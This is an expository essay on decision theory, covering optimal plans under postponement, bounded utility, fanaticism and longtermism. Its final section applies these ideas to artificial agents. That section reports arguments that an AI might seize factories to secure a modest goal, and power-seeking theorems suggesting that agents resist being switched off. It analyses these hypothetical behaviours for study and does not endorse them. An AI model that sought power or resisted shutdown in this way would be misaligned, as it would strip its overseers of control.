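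A plan is thrifty if the first two quantities are equal, and equalizing if the last two are. It is optimal exactly when all three are equal, which means it is both thrifty and equalizing. The course notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) describe a thrifty plan as one that makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes". An equalizing plan eventually turns the value of the gambler's position into utility. In *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, Hordijk (1975) uses the same test for sequential decisions with rewards along the way, and calls thrifty plans "conserving".

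When p is 0.4, Ruth's 50 units have a value of 0.4. If she stakes them all, she has a 0.4 chance of a fortune with value 1 and a 0.6 chance of one with value 0, so the expected value is still 0.4. Both fortunes have a utility equal to their value, so the plan is equalizing too. If she first stakes a single unit, she ends up with either 51 units, with a value of about 0.403, or 49 units, with a value of about 0.376. The expected value drops to 0.387, and no later play can recover the difference.

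Now suppose she keeps her 50 units and every day puts off the bet until tomorrow. Her plan is thrifty, because the value of her fortune stays at 0.4 and she never makes a mistake she couldn't fix the next day. But it isn't equalizing, because she never buys the car and her utility is 0.

### The wine that always improves

The philosopher John Pollock described a purer case of postponement in 1983. As Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes him, a bottle of fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. He asked when we should drink it.

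Suppose Ruth owns such a bottle. Drinking it on day n has a utility of 1 − 1/n, and never drinking it has a utility of 0. Ross gives a problem with the same numbers, which he credits to Ralph Strauch. At position i, the agent either accepts a final reward of 1 − 1/i or receives nothing and moves on to position i + 1.

No plan is optimal for Ruth. Drinking on any given day is worse than drinking the day after, and never drinking is worse than drinking on day 2. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because an average of utilities below 1 is also below 1, and drinking on some fixed day far enough ahead is better.

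An unopened bottle is worth 1 on every day, because she can get as close to 1 as she likes by waiting long enough. Waiting preserves this value, but drinking on day n yields only 1 − 1/n, a loss of 1/n. A plan to drink on some day is therefore equalizing but not thrifty, while the plan never to drink is thrifty but not equalizing.

Good plans are still easy to find. Ruth can come within 0.01 of the upper limit by drinking on day 100, and within one in a million by drinking on day 1,000,000. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, gives exact conditions for a plan to be within a given margin of the best, a question Dubins and Savage had not considered. In terms of the inequality above, the value a plan loses through mistakes and the value it never turns into utility must add up to no more than the margin. Furukawa (1980), in *Nearly Optimal Policies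 and Stopping Times in Markov Decision Processes*, proves that in a broad class of problems, some nearly optimal plan is certain to stop within a fixed number of steps.

The wine example also shows a limit to the rule that a far-sighted agent should choose the successor state with the highest value. On day 100, drinking gives Ruth 0.99 and waiting leads to a state with a value of 1. By this rule she should wait, and the same is true every day, so she never drinks the wine. Ross uses Strauch's example to show that a plan can follow this rule at every step without being optimal. If Ruth only compared drinking today with drinking tomorrow, she would also keep waiting, since tomorrow's wine is always better.

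The difficulty comes from a jump in her utility, not from the bound. She would still have no best day if the wine had a utility of n on day n, without any upper limit. In her original, bounded case, utility approaches 1 as the day of drinking moves further into the future, but it is 0 if she never opens the bottle. If owning the bottle forever had a utility of 1, waiting forever would be optimal. Epstein's theorem excludes such jumps because it requires utility to be continuous in the product topology, where "drink on day n" converges to "never drink" as n grows.

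Hordijk proves that an optimal plan exists if there are finitely many states and finitely many actions in each. Finitely many states alone are not enough, as his counterexample shows. Rescaled here to a maximum utility of 1, it has an agent choose a number a each day. The agent receives a prize of 0.5 with probability a and a prize of 1 with probability up to √a, and otherwise tries again the next day. With a = 0.01, the daily chances of the two prizes are 0.01 and 0.1, so the expected utility is 0.955. With a = 0.0001, it is 0.995. A smaller positive a is always better because it makes the better prize more likely to come first, but with a = 0 the agent never receives anything.

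### How discounting restores a best day

If Ruth discounts, waiting has a price. Going from day n to day n + 1 multiplies the discounted utility of drinking by

γn² / (n² − 1),

for n of at least 2. This is more than 1 only while n is below 1/√(1 − γ), so she should wait until then and drink on the next day.

| Discount factor per day | Best day | Discounted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.547 |
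| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.822 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.980 |

The ties occur because an extra day's improvement exactly makes up for the delay. In this problem, Ruth only needs to compare today with tomorrow, because once waiting another day stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again.

*Thrifty and equalizing policies* shows that a plan is equalizing if the discounted value of the agent's future state shrinks to zero. With a discount factor below 1 and bounded values, this happens under every plan. Ruth therefore can't store up value forever, and any thrifty plan is optimal. At γ = 0.9, for example, even a perfect wine drunk on day 7 would be worth only 0.531, less than the 0.547 she gets on day 4, so she only has to consider the first six days. If the wine's utility doubled every day, the same discount factor wouldn't give her a cutoff, because each day of waiting would multiply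 the discounted utility by 1.8.

A nightly risk that the bottle breaks works like a discount factor, so if the risk is 1%, Ruth should drink on day 10 or 11. Suppose instead that the bottle can't break, but each day there is a 1% chance that a guest opens it and shares it with her. Then she should never open it herself, because whenever she might give up waiting, a guest will, with probability 1, open it on a later and better day. The guests make waiting equalizing, and her expected utility from the start is about 0.95.

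Impatient people have a best day to drink the wine, but that doesn't give Ruth a reason to discount if she doesn't already. If she adopted a discount factor of 0.99 just to reach a decision, she would be choosing by preferences she doesn't have.

### What should a patient agent do?

The wine is one of several puzzles in which each step improves the agent's position but the whole series leaves the agent badly off. *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (Barrett and Arntzenius) describes an agent that makes the greatest possible profit on each of an infinite series of transactions and ends up worse off than one that makes the least. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which a bank repeatedly offers a man ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. The offers speed up so that infinitely many fit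 into an hour. His pile grows by nine roubles each time, but at the end of the hour he has none, because he burned number 1 at the first offer, number 2 at the second, and so on.

One response is that each choice is rational but the pattern of choices is not. Arntzenius and his co-authors reject this because people face decisions one at a time, and a rule that applies only to the whole pattern gives them no motive to choose differently at any point. White (2017) also finds the response inadequate for a related puzzle, Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", in which a person repeatedly accepts money to turn up an electric current, each time by an amount too small to feel.

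Another proposal is to settle for something good enough. *We Are Optimizers* gives the example of selling a house. An optimizer takes the best possible price, while a satisficer stops looking once an offer is good enough. Critics of satisficing find it hard to see why anyone would knowingly take a worse option. This objection has less force here, since Ruth will end up with a worse option than she could have had whatever she does. But a standard such as 0.99 doesn't explain why she should drink on day 100 when the wine would be better on day 101. A house seller can justify stopping because further searching takes time and money, but Ruth loses nothing by waiting one more day.

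Pollock later argued in *Against Optimality* that looking for the best plan is usually a mistake, because an agent in the real world can nearly always improve a plan by adding steps towards some unrelated goal. For example, an office robot choosing where to deliver a document may do better to make the worse delivery and then recharge its battery than to make the better delivery alone. A plan for every possible situation couldn't be extended in this way, but with only 300 yes-or-no features to track, it would have to cover about 10^90 situations. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, Pollock (2013) says the aim must be to find good master plans, each combining all the plans that an agent has adopted and not yet carried out, and "improve them as better ones come along".

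This is sensible advice for an agent that has trouble finding better plans, but Ruth finds them easily. If she plans to drink on day 100, she can see at once that day 101 is better, so if she adopted every improvement, she would postpone drinking forever.

One can also deny that the question has an answer. The forum post *The Number Choosing Game* argues from a similar case that perfect rationality, understood as always maximising utility, doesn't exist even in theory. Arntzenius and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. When no option is best, they would rank the options by how rational they are instead of asking which one is rational without qualification. They imagine that God offers you any finite lifespan you like. If your utility rises with lifespan but has an upper bound, they suggest picking a very long one, which brings you close to the bound. If your utility is proportional to lifespan,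 even this vague guideline is unavailable.

A bound therefore lets Ruth measure what she gives up by drinking on a given day. If she drinks on day 100, waiting longer would have gained her less than 0.01, however long she waited. If the utility of drinking on day n were n, there would be no limit to what she could have gained by waiting, whichever day she chose. However, the bound doesn't determine how small a loss she should accept, and a strict enough standard could keep her waiting for ten thousand years.

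Even after choosing a date, she has to keep to it. Suppose she knows on which days she would drink the wine if she still had it. On any day, she should wait if she would drink it on a later day, and otherwise drink it. If there were no days on which she would drink it, she should drink it today. If there were a last such day, she would have no reason to wait on the day after, so she should drink the wine then, which contradicts the assumption that the earlier day was the last. If there were infinitely many such days, she should wait on each of them. So no pattern of daily choices would still be best on every day if she foresaw it.

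Arntzenius and colleagues argue that an agent in such cases needs the power to bind itself. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She may eat any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Whatever she does with the others, taking one more piece is better than refusing it. If she is sure that no choice affects her later ones, she will take every piece and lose the Garden. Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help if she can change her mind, because the next piece will be just as tempting. In their view, Eve is rational throughout and loses the Garden only because she can't bind herself.

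It may seem odd that a perfectly rational agent whose preferences never change should need protection from its own later choices. Someone who thinks that rational people carry out the plans they had good reason to adopt would say that Eve lacks more than an external restraint. Even if Ruth binds herself, she still faces the original difficulty of choosing a day, as Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge for Eve's choice of a plan. A cabinet with a lock that opens on day 100 would only stop Ruth from drinking too early, when the danger is that she will wait too long. She would do better to give the bottle to a friend, with firm instructions to pour it on day 100 whatever she says by then.

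## Must utility be bounded, and what does a bound do to small chances of vast long-run gains?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow unbounded utility as long as every lottery has finitely many outcomes. Unbounded utility causes problems when an agent must also rank every lottery with infinitely many outcomes. Accepting a bound matters for planning because it limits how much a small chance of changing the future can be worth, however large that future is.

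### Where the axioms run into trouble

Suppose Ruth's utility is her wealth in dollars, with no upper limit. If a lottery has finitely many prizes, its expected utility is a finite sum of finite numbers, so she can compare any two such lotteries and satisfy all four axioms, including continuity. She is indifferent between a certain $1 and a 1 in 10^100 chance of $10^100.

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described the type of game now known as the St Petersburg paradox. In the usual version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite, yet most people would pay no more than a few dollars to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people care about the logarithm of their wealth. On that view, someone with $1,000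 should pay at most about $5.97.

The problem returns with larger prizes if utility has no upper bound. For every n, there is then some outcome with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. Let S be the lottery that gives the nth of these outcomes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Each outcome adds at least 1 to the expected utility of S, so that expected utility is infinite.

The continuity axiom fails. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, and let y be an outcome with a utility of 1. If we replace every prize in S after the Nth with nothing, we get a lottery with finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of at least N. S never pays less than this lottery, so it is at least as good, and therefore better than y. Continuity then requires some probability p at which Ruth is indifferent between y and a gamble that gives S with probability p and nothing otherwise. No such p exists. If p is 0, the gamble is worse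 than y. If p is above 0, the gamble is worth at least pN for every N, so it is better than y. Beckstead and Thomas trace this point back at least to Kenneth Arrow in 1965.

S is also better than every prize it can pay. Suppose Ruth owns a ticket for S, and a friend owns a ticket for a separate lottery of the same kind. Whatever prize Ruth wins, she will want to swap it for her friend's unplayed ticket, and would give up a little utility to do so, even though the two tickets were equally good before either lottery took place.

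### Menger and Savage

The mathematician Karl Menger argued in 1934 that only bounded utility functions avoid such problems. His game pays a player with wealth W the amount

W · e^(2ⁿ) − W

if the first heads comes on toss n. The logarithm of her wealth then rises by 2ⁿ, so her expected gain in utility is infinite. Samuelson called the paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism".

In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) disagreed with Menger, arguing that he had neglected the price of the ticket. Even the worst result in Menger's game pays about 6.4 times the player's wealth, so someone who stakes her whole fortune is certain to come out ahead. Peters also argues that logarithmic utility remains tenable because it rules out any price that might leave the player with nothing.

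He is right about that game, but the difficulty returns if the game pays nothing when the first toss lands heads and is otherwise the same. Ruth now has an even chance of losing whatever she pays. Under logarithmic utility, she should still pay $999.99 of her $1,000 for a ticket, because an infinite expected gain outweighs any finite loss. If her utility is the square root of wealth, as Gabriel Cramer had suggested, she should pay the full $1,000.

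Leonard Savage's axioms, published in 1954, also imply that utility is bounded, but by a different argument. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each way the world might turn out. Any such assignment counts as an act, including S. His seventh axiom requires that if one act is at least as good as every possible outcome of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act. Fishburn later published a proof of the bound and credited the main idea to Savage.

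If we improve the prize that S pays on the first toss, the new lottery, S⁺, is better than S, because it pays more with probability one half and the same otherwise. But S is better than every prize in S⁺, so by the seventh axiom S is at least as good as S⁺. These two rankings contradict each other, so no lottery like S can exist and utility must be bounded. The argument requires Ruth to rank every conceivable act, much as Koopmans's agent had to rank every conceivable stream.

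### Agents that consider every computable world

Ruth could reply that nobody will ever offer her S. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, shows that for some agents every available option is like S. His agent exchanges actions and perceptions with an environment it doesn't fully know. He assumes that:

- the agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning one that a program could simulate, and a program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities,
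- the agent's utility depends only on its sequence of perceptions, and
- for any number m, a program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees a utility of at least m.

The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined.

The proof relies on short programs that produce enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. B isn't computable, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program, some environment runs the program and then gives the agent perceptions whose utility is at least the program's output. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, so they can't always shrink as fast as B grows. So infinitely many environments have a utility of at least 1 divided by their probability, and each adds at least 1 to the expected utility.

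Experience can't rule out environments of this kind, because they can match everything the agent has perceived so far, and they produce the same perceptions whatever the agent does. An agent like this can't use expected utility to compare even two ways of spending the next minute, let alone two plans for the next century. If its utility were bounded, every policy would have a finite expected utility.

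De Blanc calls the assumption about perceptions perhaps his most questionable, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about the families themselves. The assumption about probabilities also matters. In the discussion of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a reader imagines an agent that gets one unit of utility per planet and thinks the universe has exactly n planets with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The agent's expected utility is only 2, even though its utility is unbounded. Another reader objects that these probabilities make large universes strangely improbable. De Blanc's agent couldn't assign these probabilities, because a short program can describe a universe with an enormous number of planets.

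### Restricting the lotteries instead

Utility can also stay unbounded if an agent need not rank every lottery. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives axioms for a set of lotteries that all have finite expected utility, which can include lotteries with infinitely many outcomes without forcing a bound. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, similarly extends Savage's theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's to cover, for example, normal distributions. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes axioms that admit the St Petersburg game as a second-class option but exclude a version in which the payments alternate between gains and losses.

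Some replies restrict the game itself. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) reports that the most popular explanations are still a bound on utility and a limit on the number of tosses. With at most forty tosses, the original game has an expected payment of $20. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) argues that utility needs no bound if wealth has one. But a bound on wealth also bounds a utility function such as W.

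The axioms therefore leave a choice between bounding utility and leaving some conceivable lotteries unranked. Leaving them unranked matters little if they are only thought experiments, but it is a serious problem if de Blanc's assumptions hold, because all of the agent's options are then lotteries of this kind.

The philosopher Vann McGee's argument for a bound uses only lotteries with a few outcomes. In a simple version, a series of bets again depends on coin tosses. Bet n loses if the first heads comes on toss n, wins if it comes later, and is called off if it came earlier.

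| Bet | Loss in utility | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 32 | 48 |

Each bet has an expected utility of 1, and the series continues with ever larger stakes. But if Ruth accepts them all, she loses exactly 1 overall if heads ever comes up, which happens with probability 1. If the first heads is on toss 4, for example, she wins 3 + 8 + 20 = 31 and loses 32.

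A bound rules out the stakes in McGee's example. But nobody can accept infinitely many bets, and McGee himself thought the example mattered more for theory than for practice. A bound also wouldn't stop Eve from losing the Garden by eating the apple piece by piece.

### The most a small chance can add

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a plan changes the final outcome with probability p and otherwise makes no difference. The plan's effect on expected utility is p times the average change in utility when it does make a difference. That change can't exceed 1, so the plan can add at most p. This limit is the same whether a good outcome lasts for a century or a trillion years, and however many people live in it.

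Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000. One charity would spend the money on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be everywhere in the far future. Donating to it has a tiny probability of leading to infinitely many blissful lives.

Suppose the research has a 1 in 10^100 chance of success and the number of lives at stake is finite. If the donor's utility is unbounded and equals the number of lives, she should fund the research whenever more than 10^100 lives are at stake. If her utility is bounded between 0 and 1, the research can add at most 10^−100 to her expected utility, so she should buy bednets as long as one life adds more than that.

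The last condition matters because one life may add very little utility. If x is the number of lives and her utility is 1 − e^(−x/K), with K equal to ten billion, one life adds about 10^−10 when x starts at 0. A one-in-a-billion chance of a vast number of lives would then be worth ten times as much as the bednets. Bounded utility therefore makes her ignore only those long shots whose probability is small compared with the utility she could gain for certain.

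### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid both extremes. In their example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering such trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10²¹.

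Suppose Ruth's utility for N more years is N/(N + 100), which lies between 0 and 1.

| Trades | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.4990 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.994 | 0.9939 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below 10^−21 | below 10^−21 |

She accepts five trades and refuses the sixth. She had to refuse a trade at some point, because the last ticket can't be worth more than its probability of working. After five trades, she wouldn't give up another 0.1% of her chance for any number of years, since 100,000 years already has a utility slightly above 0.999.

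If her utility were N, each trade would multiply her expected utility by 9.99, and she would accept them all. With ln(1 + N), which is also unbounded, she would stop after about a thousand trades, when her chance of living is about 37%. But the devil could get her to keep trading by raising the prizes faster, because with unbounded utility some prize is always large enough to make up for a slightly lower probability.

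Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it sometimes refuses any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. They call a theory reckless if it would give up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A theory that avoids both must deny transitivity. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility for finite payoffs has an upper bound, and reckless if it doesn't.

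### The case against refusing

Refusing the sixth trade may seem sensible, as few people know what they would do with a million years. Refusing is harder to accept when the payoffs are other people's lives. Suppose a raffle has a 0.1 chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make the mechanism save 10,000, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. This looks like a clear improvement. A second change, which also looks like an improvement, would save 100,000 people, or 998 with the same chance of a fault. After a thousand such changes, the raffle saves 10^1003 people with probability 0.099, and nobody otherwise. A timid theory can rank this below the original raffle, even though every change seemed to improve it.

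Bounded utility can also require extreme caution at ordinary odds. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, one option gives 10^10 years of happy life if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. A second option gives 10^80 years of happy life for heads, but one more second of misery for tails. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the bound, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

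A bounded utility function can still lead an agent to focus on unlikely possibilities. In a utopia, for example, historians might be almost certain that the past was equally good. If they are right, utility is already near its upper bound, and benefiting everyone alive would add almost nothing. If a conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible, helping a few people would add much more. An altruist might therefore choose an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone alive only if the historians are right.

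*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends a bound on utility by introspection. When its author imagines ever better utopias, each improvement seems to matter less, as if their value were approaching a limit. One reader objects that someone near the limit would end up "jaded beyond all caring", but small differences in utility can guide choices as well as large ones. The introspection is still weak evidence, because people find it hard to imagine the difference between a billion happy lives and a trillion, whatever their values.

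### The case for and against accepting

Wilkinson defends what he calls fanaticism, the view that for any sure gain and any positive probability, some larger gain with that probability is better. This view is nearly the same as recklessness. He accepts that it is counterintuitive but gives little weight to intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

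Wilkinson argues that multiplying all the values in two options by the same number shouldn't change which is better. With the bounded utility function x/(1 + x), it sometimes does. A 0.9 chance of 2 is better than a certain 1, with an expected utility of 0.6 against 0.5. If we multiply the amounts by 100, the certain option is better, with 0.99 against 0.90. Wilkinson thinks this reversal would make sense for money or apples, which are useful for something else, but not for moral value itself. A defender of bounded utility can answer that the function describes how to weigh risks and is compatible with each life having the same value. No bounded function that keeps increasing can satisfy Wilkinson's principle, so accepting the principle already means rejecting the bound.

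Wilkinson's "Indology objection" concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. Suppose Ruth would choose a safe option over a risky one whatever she learned about how good life was there. Wilkinson shows that if she is uncertain enough about that past, stochastic dominance can still make the risky option better. She would then have to choose it, even though she knows that research would change her mind whatever it found. An agent that maximises the expected value of a bounded utility function avoids this inconsistency, because if the safe option has higher expected utility for every possible past, it also has higher expected utility overall. However, such an agent faces the Egyptology objection instead.

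*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) also concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be upheld in full generality. But recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas prove, with weak further assumptions, that a reckless agent must prefer any positive chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. They imagine a civilisation that is nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. It could use its resources to build a utopia, but if it is reckless, it will probably use nearly all of them to look for an infinite payoff, and it may never become certain enough to stop.

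Someone unsure whether utility is bounded may end up with an unbounded utility function. Suppose she applies expected-utility theory to her uncertainty about values, and prefers one option to another whenever every theory she takes seriously ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of those theories' functions. If any of those functions is unbounded, the sum is too, however little weight that function has. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could treat this as a reason to reject expected-utility theory for uncertainty about values.

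### How much weight the far future gets

Longtermism is roughly the view that the best action typically depends on effects in the far future. According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against a strong version of this view. A bound on utility weakens the case for longtermism when that case depends on a minute chance of affecting an enormous number of lives, but not when the chance is substantial.

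The table below compares three projects under an unbounded utility function, x, and a bounded one, 1 − e^(−x/K), where x is the number of lives, counted from 0.

| Project | Unbounded | Bounded, K = 10 billion | Bounded, K = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 1,000 lives for certain | 1,000 | 10^−7 | 10^−5 |
| 10^−6 chance of 10^16 future lives | 10^10 | 10^−6 | 10^−6 |
| 10^−12 chance of 10^30 future lives | 10^18 | 10^−12 | 10^−12 |

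The unbounded agent chooses the least likely project because so many lives are at stake. The agent with K equal to ten billion also chooses a far-future project, but the one with the better chance of success. The agent with K equal to 100 million saves the thousand people now. The two bounded agents have the same utility bounds and differ only in how quickly they approach the upper one. If a project had a 1% chance of securing 10^16 future lives, its expected utility would be 0.01 for either agent, and both would choose it over saving the thousand.

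## Would a bounded utility function keep an artificial agent from planning far ahead?

A bounded utility function limits how much an artificial agent can gain from further effort, but the agent still has a reason to make success more likely, which can take long-range planning. How far ahead it plans depends on which events affect its utility and, if developers trained it with rewards, on how many later rewards counted in training.

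### Making sure of ten paperclips

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal could find a use for almost unlimited resources. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 12* illustrates this with an agent that wants only to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, the agent always prefers trying to become more certain that there are ten to stopping.

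Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if its history ends with ten paperclips and 0 otherwise. It is 99% sure of success, so stopping now has an expected utility of 0.99. A recount would let it correct a mistake and raise its expected utility to 0.991, so the agent prefers to recount if doing so has no downside. It also prefers any other action without a downside that raises the probability of success, however slightly, such as installing better cameras, buying a second warehouse, or guarding the paperclips for the next thousand years.

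All these precautions together can add at most 0.01, which matters if some of them are risky. Suppose the agent could seize the world's factories and use them to protect its paperclips. Success is certain if the attempt works, but people melt the paperclips down if it fails. The agent should then make the attempt only if the chance of it working is more than 99%. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips would try even with a 1% chance, provided the factories could make a few thousand.

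A bound can therefore restrain an agent that would probably fail, but not one that is almost sure to succeed. The method the agent should use depends on the odds, as does a gambler's choice between bold and timid play.

### Costs, dates and thresholds

One reply is that every precaution uses resources or has side effects, and that a sensible designer would make the utility function penalize these. Suppose success has a utility of 1, and each precaution removes 90% of the remaining doubt but lowers utility by 0.0001. The first precaution raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. The second adds 0.0009, but the third would add only 0.00009, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops after two.

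This works for the effects that the designer has penalized, but any others still don't reduce the agent's utility. Keeping the whole function bounded also requires a maximum penalty for side effects. Once an agent has incurred nearly all of that penalty, further damage barely lowers its utility.

Another reply is to give the goal a date. If the agent's utility depends only on whether ten paperclips exist at noon today, nothing it does after noon can change the result, so it has no reason to keep checking. This shortens the agent's horizon, but only because the date is near. An agent with the same two utilities and a date in the year 3000 has reason to plan for centuries.

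An instruction to deliver a parcel as soon as possible sets no fixed deadline. The agent will deliver the parcel quickly, but may then spend years making sure that it did, since a late delivery is better than none. Even a fixed deadline doesn't restrict what the agent does before it, and a capable agent might do a great deal in one morning.

A goal that recurs every year makes the distant future matter to the agent again, but also gives it more to lose. Suppose the agent succeeds each year with probability 0.999, and a drastic reorganisation would raise this to 0.9999 but has a 1% chance of ending production for good. If it reorganised, its chance of success in any year would be 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 0.990, which is below the current 0.999, so it leaves things as they are. If the chance of ending production were only 0.01%, the chance of success in any year would be about 0.9998 and the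 agent would reorganise.

The agent could also accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.99. But a plan to seize the factories would also qualify if it had a 0.999 probability of success, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a harmless one.

Such an agent also violates the independence axiom. It is indifferent between a plan that succeeds with probability 0.99 and one that succeeds with probability 0.995. If a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead, the probabilities fall to 0.495 and 0.4975. Both are below the threshold, so the agent now prefers the second plan. A bounded utility function alone would not produce this threshold, which is a change to the agent's decision rule.

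### Why so many goals favour staying switched on

Bostrom's argument is an instance of a broader claim, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as resources and survival. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Each state has a reward, and the agent follows a policy that is optimal for some discount factor γ.

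Suppose an agent can either switch itself off forever or enter a control room. From there, it can stay or move permanently to a laboratory or a library. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 to the four states (off, control room, laboratory and library), one to each. The table shows in how many of these the agent should stay on.

| Discount factor | Arrangements in which the agent should stay on |
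|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 24 |
| 0.3 | 14 of 24 |
| 0.55 | 16 of 24 |
| 0.9 | 18 of 24 |

When γ is 0, the agent compares only the next states, and in half the arrangements the control room has a higher reward than being off. When γ is 0.9, the agent switches itself off only if being off has the highest reward of all. For values in between, the agent's choice in some arrangements depends on γ. If being off has a reward of 0.6, the control room 0.2 and the laboratory 1, the agent prefers the control room only when γ is above 0.5, the same threshold as in Ruth's choice between the courier job and the training year.

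The rewards lie between 0 and 1 in every row. Multiplying them all by a million would not change any of the counts, so the tendency to stay on varies with the discount factor, not with the range of the rewards.

For environments like this one, the proof swaps the reward for being off with the reward for being in the control room. If switching off was strictly better before the swap, staying on is strictly better after it, because the agent can stay in the control room forever and get what it would previously have got by being off. So at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour staying on as favour switching off. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions in this sense, counting the ways of rearranging the same rewards. The result holds for every discount factor from 0 to 1, though at 0 the two numbers may be equal.

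The first theorem requires the options on one side to contain a copy of the options on the other, which is rare in realistic environments. A second theorem applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. These agents tend to choose actions that leave them more final situations to choose from. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a dead player can only stay dead, so most reward functions on the game's states favour staying alive. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with a discount factor γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

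They define a state's power as the average, over many reward functions, of the best normalised discounted reward an agent can get from the next period on. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the control room has a power of 3/4 and being off has a power of 1/2, whatever the discount factor. The bound makes the average well defined, but the theorems about which action is optimal don't require it.

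An action that leads to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

The theorems also concern optimal policies in fully observable environments, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal and often see only part of their surroundings. Designers also don't choose reward functions by shuffling rewards among states. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that advanced AI will seek power. Even if power would help with most goals, someone making that argument must still show that the goals developers actually give their systems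 are among them, and that the help outweighs the drawbacks of seeking power.

### World, experience and output

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes agents whose objectives concern states of the world, their own experience, or their own output. He doesn't claim that this list is complete. He thinks the first kind of objective leads too easily to long-range planning. The second could lead an agent to gather resources so it can run simulations of itself having the right experiences. He considers the third the most likely to be safe, because such an agent need not consider how its output affects the world.

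He uses "output" to mean the answer the program computes, not the pattern of charges in a computer's memory. That pattern is part of the world, and an agent that cared about it might protect the computer.

One objection is that we can turn any objective about the world into an objective about output by scoring each output by the expected utility of its consequences. Ruth's expected utilities for practice and the film are scores of this kind, because they took tomorrow's test into account. Hubinger accepts the objection and narrows his proposal to scores that don't depend on the output's consequences. A predictor that aims only to match its training data would have such an objective. But making a prediction can cause it to come true, and Hubinger acknowledges that his distinction doesn't rule this out.

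His claim about world states is harder to defend if he means that preferences over them require long-range planning. An agent that ranks actions only by the next state of the world has an objective about the world and breaks none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, yet it never plans past the next step. It also has no motive to make its later self more far-sighted, because it doesn't care what happens later. So an objective about the world leads to long-range planning only if it also covers the distant future.

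The claim is more plausible as a warning about training. A developer who rewards a system for useful changes in the world may not know whether it has learned to care about the next state or about all later ones, since both could produce the same behaviour during training.

### Training an agent to optimise one step at a time

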